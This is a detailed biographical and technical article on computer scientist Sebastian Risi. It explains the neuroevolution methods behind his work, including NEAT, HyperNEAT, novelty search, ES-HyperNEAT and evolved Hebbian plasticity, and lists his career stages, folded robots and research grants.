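# Sebastian Risi: career and research, from Kenneth Stanley's lab to IT University of Copenhagen and Sakana AI

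## His career in dates and the field he entered

Sebastian Risi is a computer scientist who works on neuroevolution, the design of neural networks by simulated evolution. A neural network is a program built from simple units (neurons) that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Its behaviour depends on the weights and on which neurons are connected. Risi trained in Germany and the United States and is now a professor at the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU) and a research scientist at Sakana AI, an AI company in Tokyo. He is known for ES-HyperNEAT, a method that uses evolution to determine where to place the neurons in a large network, and for later work on networks that grow and networks that keep learning while in use.

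| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Diploma in computer science, Philipps University of Marburg |
| 2012 | PhD, University of Central Florida, under Kenneth Stanley |
| After the PhD | Postdoctoral fellow at Cornell University with Hod Lipson |
| Probably September 2013 | Joins ITU, as assistant professor |
| About 2018 | Co-founds modl.ai, which makes AI tools for game developers |
| By August 2021 | Full professor at ITU |
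| Probably by May 2025 | Research at Sakana AI, alongside the ITU chair |

The first three rows are based on Risi's profile at the IT University of Copenhagen, which doesn't give a starting date for his post there. September 2013 comes from *Sebastian Risi*, an entry in The Org, a commercial staff directory. The university's project list is consistent with that date, since Risi leads a project from April 2015, but it doesn't confirm the month. Sources differ by a year or so on when modl.ai began. Its chief executive, Christoffer Holmgård, dated the founding to 2018 in *Company*, an interview with the newsletter warmintro, while the trade site PCGamesInsider.biz gives 2017 and The Org lists Risi's role there as beginning in January 2019. Holmgård was one of the founders, so 2018 is the best guess. The Sakana AI date is inferred from "Continuous Thought Machines", a May 2025 paper listed in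 the bibliography *Sebastian Risi*, because Sakana AI counts that architecture among its own research.

According to Jensen's *Professorportræt* (2021), Risi was torn between computer science and biology when he had to choose a degree. He had written a computer game with a friend but was just as drawn to the processes by which cells assemble into precise patterns. He chose computer science, and one of the first lectures he attended at Marburg was about neural networks, which he saw as a way to keep both interests. In *Sebastian Risi*, a portrait for the Danish research fund DFF, he recalled his fascination with the idea that a system could learn a skill from examples without anyone programming it. He said he took a PhD to find out how to evolve such networks "instead of having to design their architectures myself".

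Risi extended and combined the methods of the group he joined in Florida and found uses for them, but he invented none of the basic ones. Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT in 2002. Stanley introduced the CPPN in 2007, and with David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci he published HyperNEAT in 2009. Joel Lehman and Stanley devised novelty search. Miikkulainen later wrote a textbook with Risi, and in an article for the company Cognizant he named indirect encodings and diversity among the expertise Risi brought to the book.

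### Evolution in place of gradient descent

Most neural networks today, large language models included, learn by gradient descent. The designer writes down an error function E that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight w, how E would change if w changed slightly, and the training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

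w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where η is the step size. After many such steps the network is good at the task. The procedure improves a single network, and it needs an objective with usable derivatives.

Neuroevolution needs only a score for how well a network did at a task, such as whether a robot fell over or a player won, so nobody has to specify the right action at each moment. The introduction to the textbook *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version. The algorithm starts with 100 random sets of weights for the same network, tests each on the task and keeps the best 20. It replaces the other 80 with offspring of those 20, made by crossover (taking some weights from one parent and some from another) and mutation (changing a weight at random). It then tests all 100 again and repeats the process until one of them is good enough.

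When derivatives are available, methods that use them usually outperform evolution. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* compares methods on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a small network of fixed design. Gradient descent got 98.9% of the test digits right. The best evolutionary method, CMA-ES, which adapts the size and direction of its mutations, reached 98.1%, and a simple genetic algorithm much like the loop above reached 82.4%. These are single runs, so the gap between 98.1% and 98.9% means little, but the genetic algorithm's shortfall is too large to dismiss for that reason.

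Another result in the same chapter seems to support the opposite conclusion. A simulated two-legged robot must cross random terrain, and solving the task means averaging more than 300 points over 100 consecutive trials. PPO, a common gradient-based method for learning from reward, averaged about 240 to 250. Evolution passed 300, but only when candidates were scored on their average over 16 runs, which required 16 times as much data. With one run per candidate, the best evolved walker averaged 220 to 230, below PPO. Much of evolution's advantage therefore came from the averaging, and the result is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on equal data.

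### NEAT: evolving the wiring as well

In the loop above, a person designs the network. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) evolves the design too. Its genome is a list of connections, each with a weight. The first generation is as simple as possible, with inputs connected directly to outputs. Mutations can then change a weight, add a connection between two neurons, or split a connection by inserting a new neuron. Networks grow only when these additions survive selection.

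Crossover is difficult when parent networks have different wiring. Two networks can do the same thing but list their neurons in a different order, so splicing the lists together produces a network that doesn't work. Stanley and Miikkulainen therefore gave every new connection a number marking when it first arose. To cross two parents, NEAT lines up the genes with matching numbers and picks each matching gene at random from either parent.

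New structure has a second problem, which is that it often makes a network worse at first. NEAT therefore sorts the population into species and gives each some protection from the rest. The distance between two networks is a weighted sum,

δ = a · U + b · W

where U counts the connections that only one of them has, W measures how much the weights differ on the connections they share, and a and b are constants. Networks within a set distance of each other form a species. An odd design then has time to improve before it must compete with the current champions.

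A balancing task shows most clearly what this can produce. Two poles of different lengths stand on a cart, and the network must keep both upright by pushing the cart left or right. It receives no information about how fast the cart or poles are moving. NEAT found a solution with one hidden neuron (a neuron between input and output) that feeds back into itself. This loop lets the network detect whether the poles are falling towards each other or apart without calculating each pole's speed separately. Few engineers would have thought of this design, but a person can still understand how it works.

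### Indirect encoding, CPPNs and HyperNEAT

NEAT is a direct encoding, meaning that each connection has its own gene. This works for a small controller, but a layer of 1,000 neurons fully connected to another 1,000 has a million connections, so it needs a million genes, and evolution would have to tune each one separately. Direct encodings are even more wasteful when a network has regular structure. A four-legged robot could use much the same circuit for every leg, yet with a direct encoding that circuit has to evolve four times. In his lecture slides *Indirect Encodings*, Miikkulainen (2026) describes an indirect encoding as one that compresses the genome, so that a simple description can unfold into a complex network.

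Stanley's way of writing such a description is the compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a point's coordinates and returns a value. To draw a picture, it takes the x and y coordinates of each pixel and returns a number that sets the pixel's colour. The idea comes from embryos, where chemical gradients indicate each cell's position in the body, but a CPPN computes the finished pattern directly, without simulating growth.

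Unlike an ordinary neural network, a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) uses a mixture of mathematical functions in its neurons. A Gaussian (the bell curve) gives symmetry, since it has the same value on both sides of its centre. A sine wave gives repetition. Feeding one function into another produces richer patterns. For example, sin(x²) gives repetition with variation, in the form of stripes that narrow as x grows. NEAT evolves the CPPN, choosing a function at random for each neuron it adds.

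HyperNEAT applies the same trick to wiring. Give every neuron of a large network a position on a plane. The CPPN then receives four numbers, the position of the neuron where a connection starts and that of the neuron where it ends, and returns the weight:

w = CPPN(x1, y1, x2, y2)

Suppose three input neurons sit in a row at x = −1, 0 and 1, with three outputs in a row above them at the same x values. Let the CPPN be a bell curve of the horizontal distance, w = exp(−(x2 − x1)²). The input at −1 gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 to the output directly above it, exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 to the middle output and exp(−4) ≈ 0.02 to the far one. The same short formula sets the weights for the other two inputs, making nine in all, and each input connects most strongly to the output above it. If HyperNEAT drops weights below, say, 0.2, the two longest connections disappear. With 1,000 neurons in each row, the same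 formula would set a million weights.

If a single mutation changes the formula to exp(−(x2 − x1 − 1)²), every input will connect most strongly to the output one step to its right. A direct encoding would need a set of matching mutations to make the same change.

HyperNEAT relies on regularity in a problem, and in tests it outperformed NEAT on regular tasks. Gauci and Stanley evolved networks to evaluate positions in checkers, where a piece moves by the same rules wherever it stands. HyperNEAT found good networks much faster than NEAT, and they won more often against randomised opponents. Jeff Clune, Stanley and colleagues then tested how irregular a problem could become before HyperNEAT lost its advantage. They evolved gaits for a simulated four-legged robot and made the problem less regular by adding random error to some of its joints. HyperNEAT beat NEAT when no joint or only one was faulty,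 but lost when eight or twelve were.

HyperNEAT also requires the user to decide how many hidden neurons there are and where each one goes. Inputs and outputs often have natural places, such as the squares of a board or the legs of a robot, but hidden neurons don't. Risi's doctoral work on ES-HyperNEAT addressed this problem.

### Plastic networks

In everything described so far the weights are fixed once evolution has finished. A plastic network keeps changing them while it is in use, so evolution supplies a learner in place of a finished behaviour. The usual rule goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the neurons at its two ends are active together. With a term for forgetting added, it reads

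Δw = α · o1 · o2 − β · w

where o1 and o2 are the activities of the two neurons, α is a learning rate and β a rate of decay. If α is 0.1, β is 0.02, both neurons have activity 1 and the weight stands at 0.5, the weight rises by 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. When either neuron is silent the first term is zero and the weight fades. Evolution can set α and β separately for every connection. Dario Floreano and Joseba Urzelai showed in 2000 that evolved networks of this kind could carry out one task, switching on a light, and then change over to another, travelling to a target area.

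A network can also adapt without plasticity if it has loops, which let it hold a memory in its activity while its weights stay fixed. In 2003 Stanley, Bobby Bryant and Miikkulainen compared the two approaches in a foraging task where the food in any one trial was either all good or all bad, and the network had to find out which by tasting it. Both approaches solved the task, but ordinary NEAT, with loops and fixed weights, needed about half as many generations because evolution had fewer numbers to tune. For simple tasks, then, plasticity slowed evolution and provided nothing that loops didn't already. When Risi took up the subject, it was still an open question whether plasticity would be worthwhile on harder tasks.

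### Novelty search

All these methods still need a score, and a score can be misleading. For example, a maze's exit might lie just behind a wall. If robots are scored by how close they are to the exit, one pressed against the wall scores much higher than one that has turned back towards the real route, so evolution keeps the robot at the wall and discards the other.

Lehman and Stanley's proposal was to drop the goal from the scoring altogether and reward a network for behaving unlike anything seen before. As the textbook chapter *Searching for / utilizing diversity* defines it, the novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours,

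ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ d(x, yj)

with the sum running over those neighbours, drawn from the present population and an archive of earlier candidates. The distance d compares behaviours, for instance where two robots ended up, and ignores how similar their networks are.

Novelty search sometimes finds better solutions than a direct search, even though it sounds aimless. When the score was distance walked, evolution gave a simulated two-legged robot a stiff, cautious gait that often failed. Under novelty search, the robots fell flat, leapt forward, took a few steps and toppled, and eventually evolved a walk in which the robot leans forward and moves its legs fast enough not to fall. That walk was faster and more robust. Lehman and Stanley attribute this to the failures serving as stepping stones, which a search for distance would have discarded.

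Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed CPPN images by choosing the ones they like, is a similar case. Its users arrived at a convincing skull by way of images that resembled a crescent moon, a comet and a mask. Brian Woolley and Stanley later ran evolution with that skull as the explicit goal, and the runs they showed reproduced the rough outline but missed most of the details.

But searching for novelty alone does not guarantee success. In 2017, Elliot Meyerson and Miikkulainen built an artificial landscape where progress required combining several partial solutions. Neither novelty search nor ordinary goal-directed search did much better than chance on it. Results also depend heavily on the choice of d, so someone still has to know which differences in behaviour matter. In 2016, Justin Pugh, Lisa Soros and Stanley used mazes to test methods that reward both novelty and performance.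 They found that describing a robot by where it finished worked well, but describing it by the direction it most often faced did worse than simply searching for the goal.

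## Doctoral research in Florida and the postdoctoral year at Cornell

At the University of Central Florida, Risi worked towards evolving large networks that can learn during their lifetime. There were three obstacles. Selection often favours a network with a fixed behaviour over one that is only beginning to learn. If every connection had its own learning rule, evolution would have to find a very large number of rules. And HyperNEAT still needed a person to place the hidden neurons. He addressed these problems in roughly that order in his papers from 2009 to 2012.

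### Why selection misses learning

Risi's experiments on learning used a T-maze, a test borrowed from animal research. A simulated robot drives up a corridor to a junction and turns left or right. One arm holds a large reward and the other a small one, and at some point the rewards change places. A robot that learns will try the other arm on the next trial after finding a small reward, and will then keep going there.

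Evolution has trouble producing such a robot because partial progress toward it can lower the score. In *Indirectly Encoding Neural Plasticity as a Pattern of Local Rules* (2010), Risi and Stanley used a scoring rule from earlier work by Andrea Soltoggio and colleagues, which gives 1.0 for a large reward and 0.2 for a small one, and subtracts 0.4 for a crash. Suppose the large reward is on the left for 50 trials and on the right for the next 50. A robot that always turns left scores 50 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.2 = 60. One that starts on the left and changes sides after its first small reward scores 99.2. Suppose a third robot, halfway between these two, changes its weights after the first small reward, but in a way that makes it hit the wall on all 49 remaining trials. It scores 50 + 0.2 − 49 × 0.4 = 30.6, about half as much as the robot that never reacts, so selection discards it. Researchers call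 a task deceptive when the score leads evolution away from the solution.

Novelty search can keep the clumsy robot. Suppose it compares robots by their list of outcomes, with L for a large reward, S for a small one and C for a crash. Over six trials, with the rewards swapped after the third, the robot with the fixed habit produces LLLSSS and the clumsy one produces LLLSCC. The lists differ in two places, so the clumsy robot counts as new when it first appears and can reproduce. One of its offspring may produce LLLSLL, the pattern expected from a robot that learns.

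Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009), in *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn*, tested the idea in a T-maze whose deceptiveness they could adjust. Novelty search did significantly better than selection by score. In a longer study, *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search*, Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010) examined how the two searches reached their results. Novelty search found behaviours that could serve as stepping stones to a learner, and the search by score missed them. This supports the explanation that novelty search did better because it escaped deception, and not for some unrelated reason.

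*Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors* (2014) later supported the same conclusion, using three altered versions of the T-maze in which robots had to communicate, remember or learn. Selection by score often led to simple habits that needed none of these abilities, while novelty search often produced the behaviour the researchers wanted.

These are all variations on one maze, in which a robot chooses between two arms. Coleman, Blair and Clune, in *Automated Generation of Environments to Test the General Learning Capabilities*, complain that researchers have typically tested evolved learners in only a handful of environments, too few for general conclusions. The maze also covers only a small part of the aim that Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017) describe in *Born to Learn*, a review of evolved plastic networks, which is to design learning systems autonomously by evolving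 networks that change in response to experience.

### Adaptive HyperNEAT: evolving a pattern of learning rules

Even if selection favours learners, evolution still has to find the rules that change their weights. With a direct encoding, it must find each connection's rule separately, and researchers often avoided this by evolving one rule for the whole network. Risi and Stanley suspected that learning rules, like weights, follow a pattern across a network. DNA, after all, doesn't describe each synapse in a brain separately. Their method, adaptive HyperNEAT, therefore also generates the rules with the CPPN, the small network that turns neuron positions into connection weights.

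They compared three versions. In the simplest, the CPPN has one extra output, a learning rate η for each connection, and the weight then changes by a plain Hebbian rule:

Δw = η · o1 · o2

where o1 and o2 are the activities of the neurons at the start and end of the connection. The second version, called the ABC model, has four extra outputs instead of one:

Δw = η · (A · o1 · o2 + B · o1 + C · o2)

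The algorithm runs the CPPN once per connection, before the robot starts, and stores η, A, B and C. Each connection can have its own values, but every rule has this general form. The iterated model removes that restriction. Its CPPN takes the two activities and the current weight as additional inputs and returns the change directly:

Δw = CPPN(x1, y1, x2, y2, o1, o2, w)

The program has to run this CPPN again for every connection at every time step, but evolution can produce almost any rule, and the rule can vary with position.

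The extra terms of the ABC model matter because they let a weight go down as well as up. With η = 0.1, A = 1, B = 0, C = −0.5 and the second neuron's activity at 1, the weight rises by 0.05 if the first neuron's activity is 1.0 and falls by 0.04 if it is 0.1. Under the plain rule with the same learning rate, the changes would be +0.1 and +0.01. As long as activities are positive, a plain Hebbian connection can change in only one direction, which makes it poorly suited to revising what a network has learned about a maze.

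Risi and Stanley tested all three in the T-maze. The robot had three distance sensors and a fourth sensor for the colour of the reward, which read 1.0 for a large reward and 0.1 for a small one. Three outputs moved it left, forward or right. Each robot went through four series of 100 trials, and the rewards changed places after about 50 trials in each series. They counted the task as solved at 395 points out of 400. Each small reward scored 0.8 points less than a large one, so a robot could collect at most six small rewards and still pass. It needed four of those to discover the swaps, which left two for wrong guesses at the start of a series. Although novelty search had succeeded earlier, they used ordinary selection by score to keep the comparison about learning rules.

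| Version | Standard T-maze | T-maze with four reward colours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Hebbian | Not solved | Not tested |
| ABC | Solved in 141 generations on average | Not solved |
| Iterated | Solved in 89 generations on average | Solved in 19 of 20 runs, in 367 generations on average |

The gap between 141 and 89 generations isn't statistically significant, so the more general model had no measurable advantage on the standard maze. The models did differ on the second maze, where colours 0.3 and 1.0 marked large rewards and 0.1 and 0.8 marked small ones, so a robot couldn't treat a higher number as better. When o2 is fixed, the ABC rule makes Δw a linear function of o1, which can change sign only once, but telling these four colours apart takes three sign changes. Risi and Stanley acknowledge that the ABC model might have succeeded if the network had had hidden neurons. They designed the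 second maze to require a nonlinear rule, so the result shows that such cases exist but is little evidence of how common they are.

The iterated model also requires a lot of computation. If the large network has n connections and the CPPN has m, each time step takes on the order of n operations to run the network plus n × m to update it. With a million connections and a CPPN of 30, that is about 31 million operations per step, compared with about one million without the updates. Risi and Stanley thought this might be impractical for large networks. They suggested updating the weights less often, or adding neurons that turn the plasticity of other neurons up or down, which would show when an update was needed.

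Gallego-Durán, Molina-Carmona and Llorens-Largo list adaptive HyperNEAT among the few attempts to address a limitation of HyperNEAT, that its networks stop learning once evolution ends. But the experiments used networks far smaller than the large adaptive ones Risi and Stanley hoped for. The robot's network had four inputs, three outputs and no neurons in between, which made about a dozen connections, few enough for a direct encoding to handle. The comparison also included no network with loops and fixed weights, the kind that had beaten plastic networks in the 2003 foraging task, so it couldn't show whether plasticity was worth adding.

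### ES-HyperNEAT: finding where the neurons should go

A CPPN gives a weight for a connection between any two points on the plane, including points where nobody has put a neuron. Risi, Lehman and Stanley saw that this pattern could itself indicate where neurons would be useful. If the weights are the same all over a region, ten neurons there would receive the same signal and one would do. If the weights vary, extra neurons can pick up the differences. Evolvable-substrate HyperNEAT, or ES-HyperNEAT, searches the pattern for places of the second kind ("substrate" is the field's word for the layout of neurons in space). It works as follows:

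1. Fix the start of a connection at one of the input neurons. The CPPN now gives a weight for every possible end point, which amounts to a picture drawn on the plane.
2. Divide the plane into four squares and read the weight at the centre of each.
3. Calculate the variance of the four weights. If it is above a set threshold, divide each of the squares into four again, and continue until the variance is low or the squares reach a minimum size.
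4. Prune the points this produces. A point survives only if its weight differs enough from those on both sides of it, so that neurons end up along the bands in the picture. Each surviving point becomes a hidden neuron, connected to the input with the weight found there.
5. Repeat the search from each new hidden neuron to find its connections to other hidden neurons, then find connections to the outputs in the same way. Remove any neuron that doesn't lie on a path from an input to an output.

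Suppose the four weights in step 3 are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5, each differs from it by 0.4, and the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. This exceeds a threshold of, say, 0.03, so the algorithm divides the squares further. Four equal weights have a variance of 0, so the algorithm stops there. The user no longer chooses the number of hidden neurons, although the threshold and the minimum size still influence it. A mutation that adds detail to the CPPN's pattern can add neurons to the network without any gene for them.

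The rule can miss some patterns, such as the vertical stripes w = cos(4πx) on a plane that runs from −1 to 1. The centres of the first four squares lie at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, where the weight is 1, so the variance is 0 and the search ends even though the plane has four full stripes. A related problem occurs at the start of evolution, when random CPPNs tend to produce patterns too flat to trigger any division, so the networks get no hidden neurons. The usual remedy is to make the first few divisions regardless of variance, which also catches broader stripes like these.

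Risi, Lehman and Stanley presented the first version as a proof of concept in *Evolving The Placement And Density Of Neurons In The Hyperneat Substrate* (2010). In a simple navigation task, it found working positions for hidden neurons but only matched HyperNEAT's performance, and it was slow. A connection has four coordinates, two for each end, and this version searched the whole four-dimensional space at once. The steps above belong to its successor, iterated ES-HyperNEAT, which Risi and Stanley introduced in 2011 in *Enhancing Es-Hyperneat To Evolve More Complex Regular Neural Networks*. It fixes one end of the connection and searches a two-dimensional slice for the other. At a resolution of 32 positions per axis, the full space has 32⁴, or about a million, points, while a slice has 1,024. Searching slices from 50 neurons would take about 51,000 queries, a twentieth of the total. The saving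 made finer resolutions practical, and the new version outperformed HyperNEAT on more complex tasks.

The fullest account is a 2012 journal article by Risi and Stanley, *An Enhanced Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving the Placement, Density, and Connectivity*, which includes three kinds of test. One was maze navigation, and another required a single network to handle more than one task. Schrum describes a test of this second type in *Multi-Brain HyperNEAT Experiments in the Dual Task domain*. A robot must reach the end of a hallway using distance sensors and, in a separate room, visit a series of points using compass-like sensors. Skill at one task does not help with the other, so the network must support two unrelated behaviours.

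The remaining test, the retina problem, is about modularity, meaning that separate parts of a network do separate jobs. The network has two artificial retinas of four inputs each. Each retina can show 16 patterns, eight of them valid, and the network has to judge the left and right sides independently across all 256 combinations. The ideal solution would be two small networks side by side, but HyperNEAT tends to connect everything to everything. Verbancsics and Stanley (2011), in *Constraining Connectivity to Encourage Modularity in HyperNEAT*, found that it solved the problem in 12% of runs at best. They then gave the CPPN a second output that determines whether a connection exists, and started evolution from CPPNs that favour short connections. Success rose to as much as 91%. Favouring short connections through the weights alone, without the second output, never produced a solution.

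Risi and Stanley also found that starting ES-HyperNEAT with a bias towards a desired kind of layout made the search easier. This is useful in practice, but it qualifies the claim that the method works out a network's structure for itself, because a person who supplies a good starting bias deserves some of the credit for a modular network. The evolved networks showed geometric regularity and an orderly arrangement of neurons in space, which Risi and Stanley compare to properties of natural brains.

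Speed remained a problem even after 2011. Dividing squares five levels deeper than the first four gives 5,460 positions to check from every starting neuron, and seven levels gives 87,380. The algorithm also has to check a square before it knows whether to look inside it, and every CPPN produces a different set of divisions. This suits graphics processors badly, because they are fast when they do the same operation many times at once. *Tensor-Accelerated Eager Multi-Resolution Grids for Evolving Large-Scale Substrates* (2026) presents a simple method that calculates the weights at all positions and levels at once, then applies the variance rule and discards what the old algorithm would never have reached. This wastes some calculation, but no position has to wait for another to be checked. At seven levels, with a population of 1,000, each generation ran 34 times faster. The old method ran on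 an ordinary processor and the new one on a graphics processor, so the figure includes the difference in hardware, and the task was XOR, a toy problem with two inputs. Still, the new method removes one practical reason for the algorithm's limited use.

### The dissertation

Risi's 2012 dissertation combined the two extensions of HyperNEAT into one method, adaptive ES-HyperNEAT. In this method, a single CPPN determines where the neurons are, how densely they are packed, how they are connected and how each connection changes with experience. No earlier neuroevolution method had combined these. Novelty search was a separate line of work, which changes how evolution selects but not the encoding. Risi and Stanley also published the combined method as *A Unified Approach to Evolving Plasticity and Neural Geometry*, which won the Best Student Paper Award at the 2012 International Joint Conference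 on Neural Networks, according to Risi's biography at the IT University of Copenhagen.

The last part of the dissertation covered walking robots, and Risi described the result as a step towards controllers that adapt. He and Stanley continued in 2013 with *Confronting the Challenge of Learning a Flexible Neural Controller for a Diversity of Morphologies*, on using one controller for bodies of different shapes.

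### Cornell and the folded robots

After his doctorate, Risi went to Cornell University on a fellowship from the DAAD, the German Academic Exchange Service. His host was Hod Lipson, head of the Creative Machines Lab, who had already used evolution to design simple moving robots that were then partly built by machine. At Cornell, Risi moved from evolving brains to evolving bodies. In 2013 he also co-organised a symposium of the AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI, on how researchers can or should abstract intelligence, that is, which features of natural intelligence an artificial version needs to keep.

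The main product of the fellowship was *Ribosomal robots* (Risi, Cellucci and Lipson, 2013), a conference paper on robot designs inspired by protein folding. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins by joining amino acids into a chain, which then folds into a three-dimensional shape. The same kinds of amino acid can make very different proteins, depending on their order. *1D Printing of Recyclable Robots* (Cellucci, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2017) describes a printer the group built on this principle. The printer makes a robot by bending an aluminium wire 3 mm thick that has small motors at regular intervals, each with its own battery and wireless controller. To make a different robot, users straighten the wire and feed it through again.

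For each segment of wire, a CPPN takes the segment's position along the wire and returns the direction of a 30-degree bend and the angle at which to rotate it. Two further outputs set the size and timing of each motor's swing. With two bend directions and 180 rotations per segment, a wire of 50 segments has about 10¹²⁵ possible shapes, which is too many to test. The CPPNs rarely needed more than 50 connections. NEAT evolved them in a physics simulation, with 100 designs per generation for 300 generations, and selected for both distance travelled and novelty. The distance score was adjusted to favour compact robots and penalise those that would bump into the printer during folding; a single collision halved the score. Novelty was measured here by comparing the folds in the robots' bodies instead of their behaviour.

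The printer produced three working robots from the same material: one that crawls, one that moves along a pipe and one that rolls. Cellucci and colleagues present this as the first time anyone had transferred robots encoded by a CPPN from simulation to the real world, and as a complete system that goes from a high-level goal to a finished machine. However, the researchers supplied a little more than the goal. They used the same score for all three tasks and got different robots by adjusting the limits on the motors. They gave the roller's motors identical movements and a wider range, which encouraged rolling, and restricted the pipe robot's swing because the simulation didn't model falling off.

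## Professor in Copenhagen: laboratories, grants and research

Risi was still an associate professor at the IT University of Copenhagen in 2019. In August 2021 he gave his inaugural lecture as full professor, which Jensen lists as "Creative AI: Machines that Play, Adapt, and Create". He directs the university's Creative AI Lab and co-directs its Robotics, Evolution and Art Lab (REAL). Joel Lehman, a fellow student from Stanley's group, also worked at the university for a time.

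REAL works on robots and simulated evolution. One of its prize-winning papers, listed in IT University of Copenhagen's *REAL wins big at GECCO and ALife 2018* (2018), is about how built-in mortality affects a population's ability to evolve. The Creative AI Lab has a wider range of subjects, and the staff profiles in its *People* list game design, models of how players experience a game, the safety of self-driving vehicles, and agents that can cope with situations they never met in training. The two labs share some members.

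### Grants and awards

| Date | Grant or award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 to March 2019 | flora robotica, European Union | Robots and plants that build structures together |
| July 2018 to December 2021 | STELLAR, DARPA (DKK 3,186,000) | Machines that go on learning while in use |
| July 2018 | Distinguished Young Investigator, International Society for Artificial Life | Prize for early-career research |
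| November 2019 | Sapere Aude, the Danish research fund DFF (share of DKK 12.3 million) | AI for industrial automation |
| 2019 | Google Faculty Research Award | Research support |
| 2020 | Amazon Research Award | Research support, including computing time |
| December 2022 | GROW-AI, ERC Consolidator Grant (€1.9 million) | Growing networks that learn quickly |
| July 2026 to December 2027 | Self-healing circuits, ERC Proof of Concept (DKK 1,116,000) | Chips that repair radiation damage |

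The European Commission's CORDIS page on the first project, *Flora Robotica*, describes a society of robots and natural plants that pursue shared goals by communicating and growing. The robots were to take over routine care such as watering, and together with the plants they were to produce architectural objects and living spaces. In *flora robotica*, Hamann, Wahby and colleagues list Risi as one of four researchers from REAL.

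STELLAR was closer to his doctoral work on networks that learn during their lifetime. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it through its Lifelong Learning Machines programme, and the Californian company HRL Laboratories led it. HRL Laboratories' *STELLAR System Will Enable Autonomous Systems to Learn for Life* (2018) describes a planned system that would keep improving from experience without human supervision, using mechanisms modelled on how the brain regulates learning. The sum in the table comes from IT University of Copenhagen's *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture*, which lists Stanford and Loughborough among the other partners.

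The young investigator prize is for researchers who have made important contributions before getting tenure, according to ISAL (2018). The Sapere Aude figure is the total for Risi and a colleague, Barbara Plank, according to IT University of Copenhagen's *Forskere på IT-Universitetet modtager 12,3 millioner kroner* (2019). The university's Danish announcement, *ITU-forsker sikrer midler fra Det Europæiske Forskningsråd til at udvikle kreativ AI* (Jensen, 2022), puts the GROW-AI grant at about 14.8 million kroner, or nearly 2 million euros, so the English figure of 1.9 million was probably rounded down.

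### A small rule in place of many weights

In most of the research behind these later grants, Risi and his colleagues look for a rule that each connection, cell or neuron can apply using only local information, rather than adjusting every weight in a network. The larger structure then organises itself.

The biological argument for this is that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to encode rules for growing them. In *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023) write that the human brain has 100 trillion connections and about 30,000 active genes, or more than three billion connections per gene. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this constraint the "genomic bottleneck". The hypothesis is that the bottleneck is also useful, because a short description has no room for the details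 of one environment, so the rules that fit should work in many.

Risi set out the programme in a 2021 essay, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence is Self-Organizing and Self-Assembling*, which proposed combining deep learning with self-organisation. He suggested that this might make AI less brittle and better at handling novel situations, but acknowledged that the combination brings its own problems. The GROW-AI project took up the essay's theme to investigate whether intelligence needs algorithmic growth. According to Jensen (2022), in *ITU researcher secures ERC Consolidator grant to develop rapid learning abilities*, the project aims to learn both the growth algorithms and programs that generate the most useful training tasks. Risi justified it partly by his doubts about relying on ever larger models.

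### Random networks that learn by evolved rules

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, went back to the plastic networks of Risi's doctorate with far more computing power. Every network starts its life with random weights, and evolution never touches them. It evolves only the rule by which each weight changes:

Δw = η · (A · o1 · o2 + B · o1 + C · o2 + D)

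This is the ABC rule from adaptive HyperNEAT plus a constant D, which pushes a weight up or down regardless of what the neurons are doing. Each connection has its own five coefficients. The network receives no reward while it runs, so it has to find good weights from its sensory input alone.

To evolve the coefficients, Najarro and Risi used an evolution strategy, which keeps one solution h and tests many randomly altered copies of it. It then moves h towards the alterations that scored well:

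h ← h + α/(nσ) · Σ F(h + σεi) · εi

Here n is the number of copies, εi is the random change to copy i, σ is the size of the changes, F is the score and α is a learning rate. Suppose h is a single coefficient at 0.5, with α = 0.2, σ = 0.1 and two copies. The copy with ε = 1 scores 0.6, and the copy with ε = −1 scores 0.4. Then h moves by 0.2/(2 × 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2, to 0.7. The real runs used 200 or 500 copies and up to 456,640 coefficients.

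The first test was a car-racing game in which the network's only input was the pixels on the screen. Over 100 randomly generated tracks, the plastic network averaged 872 points and a network with evolved fixed weights averaged 711. PPO, a gradient-based method, had scored 865 in other researchers' tests. The plastic network fell just short of the 900 points usually required to solve the game, but its score is still surprising because it began every track with new random weights.

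In the second test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk as far as it could. Najarro and Risi used the intact robot and one with a damaged right front leg during evolution, then tested the networks on a robot with a damaged left front leg.

| Robot | Distance with plastic weights | Distance with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | 1,019 | 1,431 |
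| Left front leg damaged (not seen in training) | 452 | 68 |

Plasticity therefore reduced the distance walked on familiar bodies by about a third but made walking possible on the unfamiliar one. The weights settled within 30 to 80 time steps, and when Najarro and Risi set a third of them to zero mid-walk, the network recovered within a few steps.

The result for the unseen body is less secure than it looks in the table, because the figures are for the best networks from a single evolutionary run and performance on the new damage varied widely. The fixed-weight network also had no loops, so the comparison did not show whether plasticity was necessary. The tests of adaptive HyperNEAT had left the same question open.

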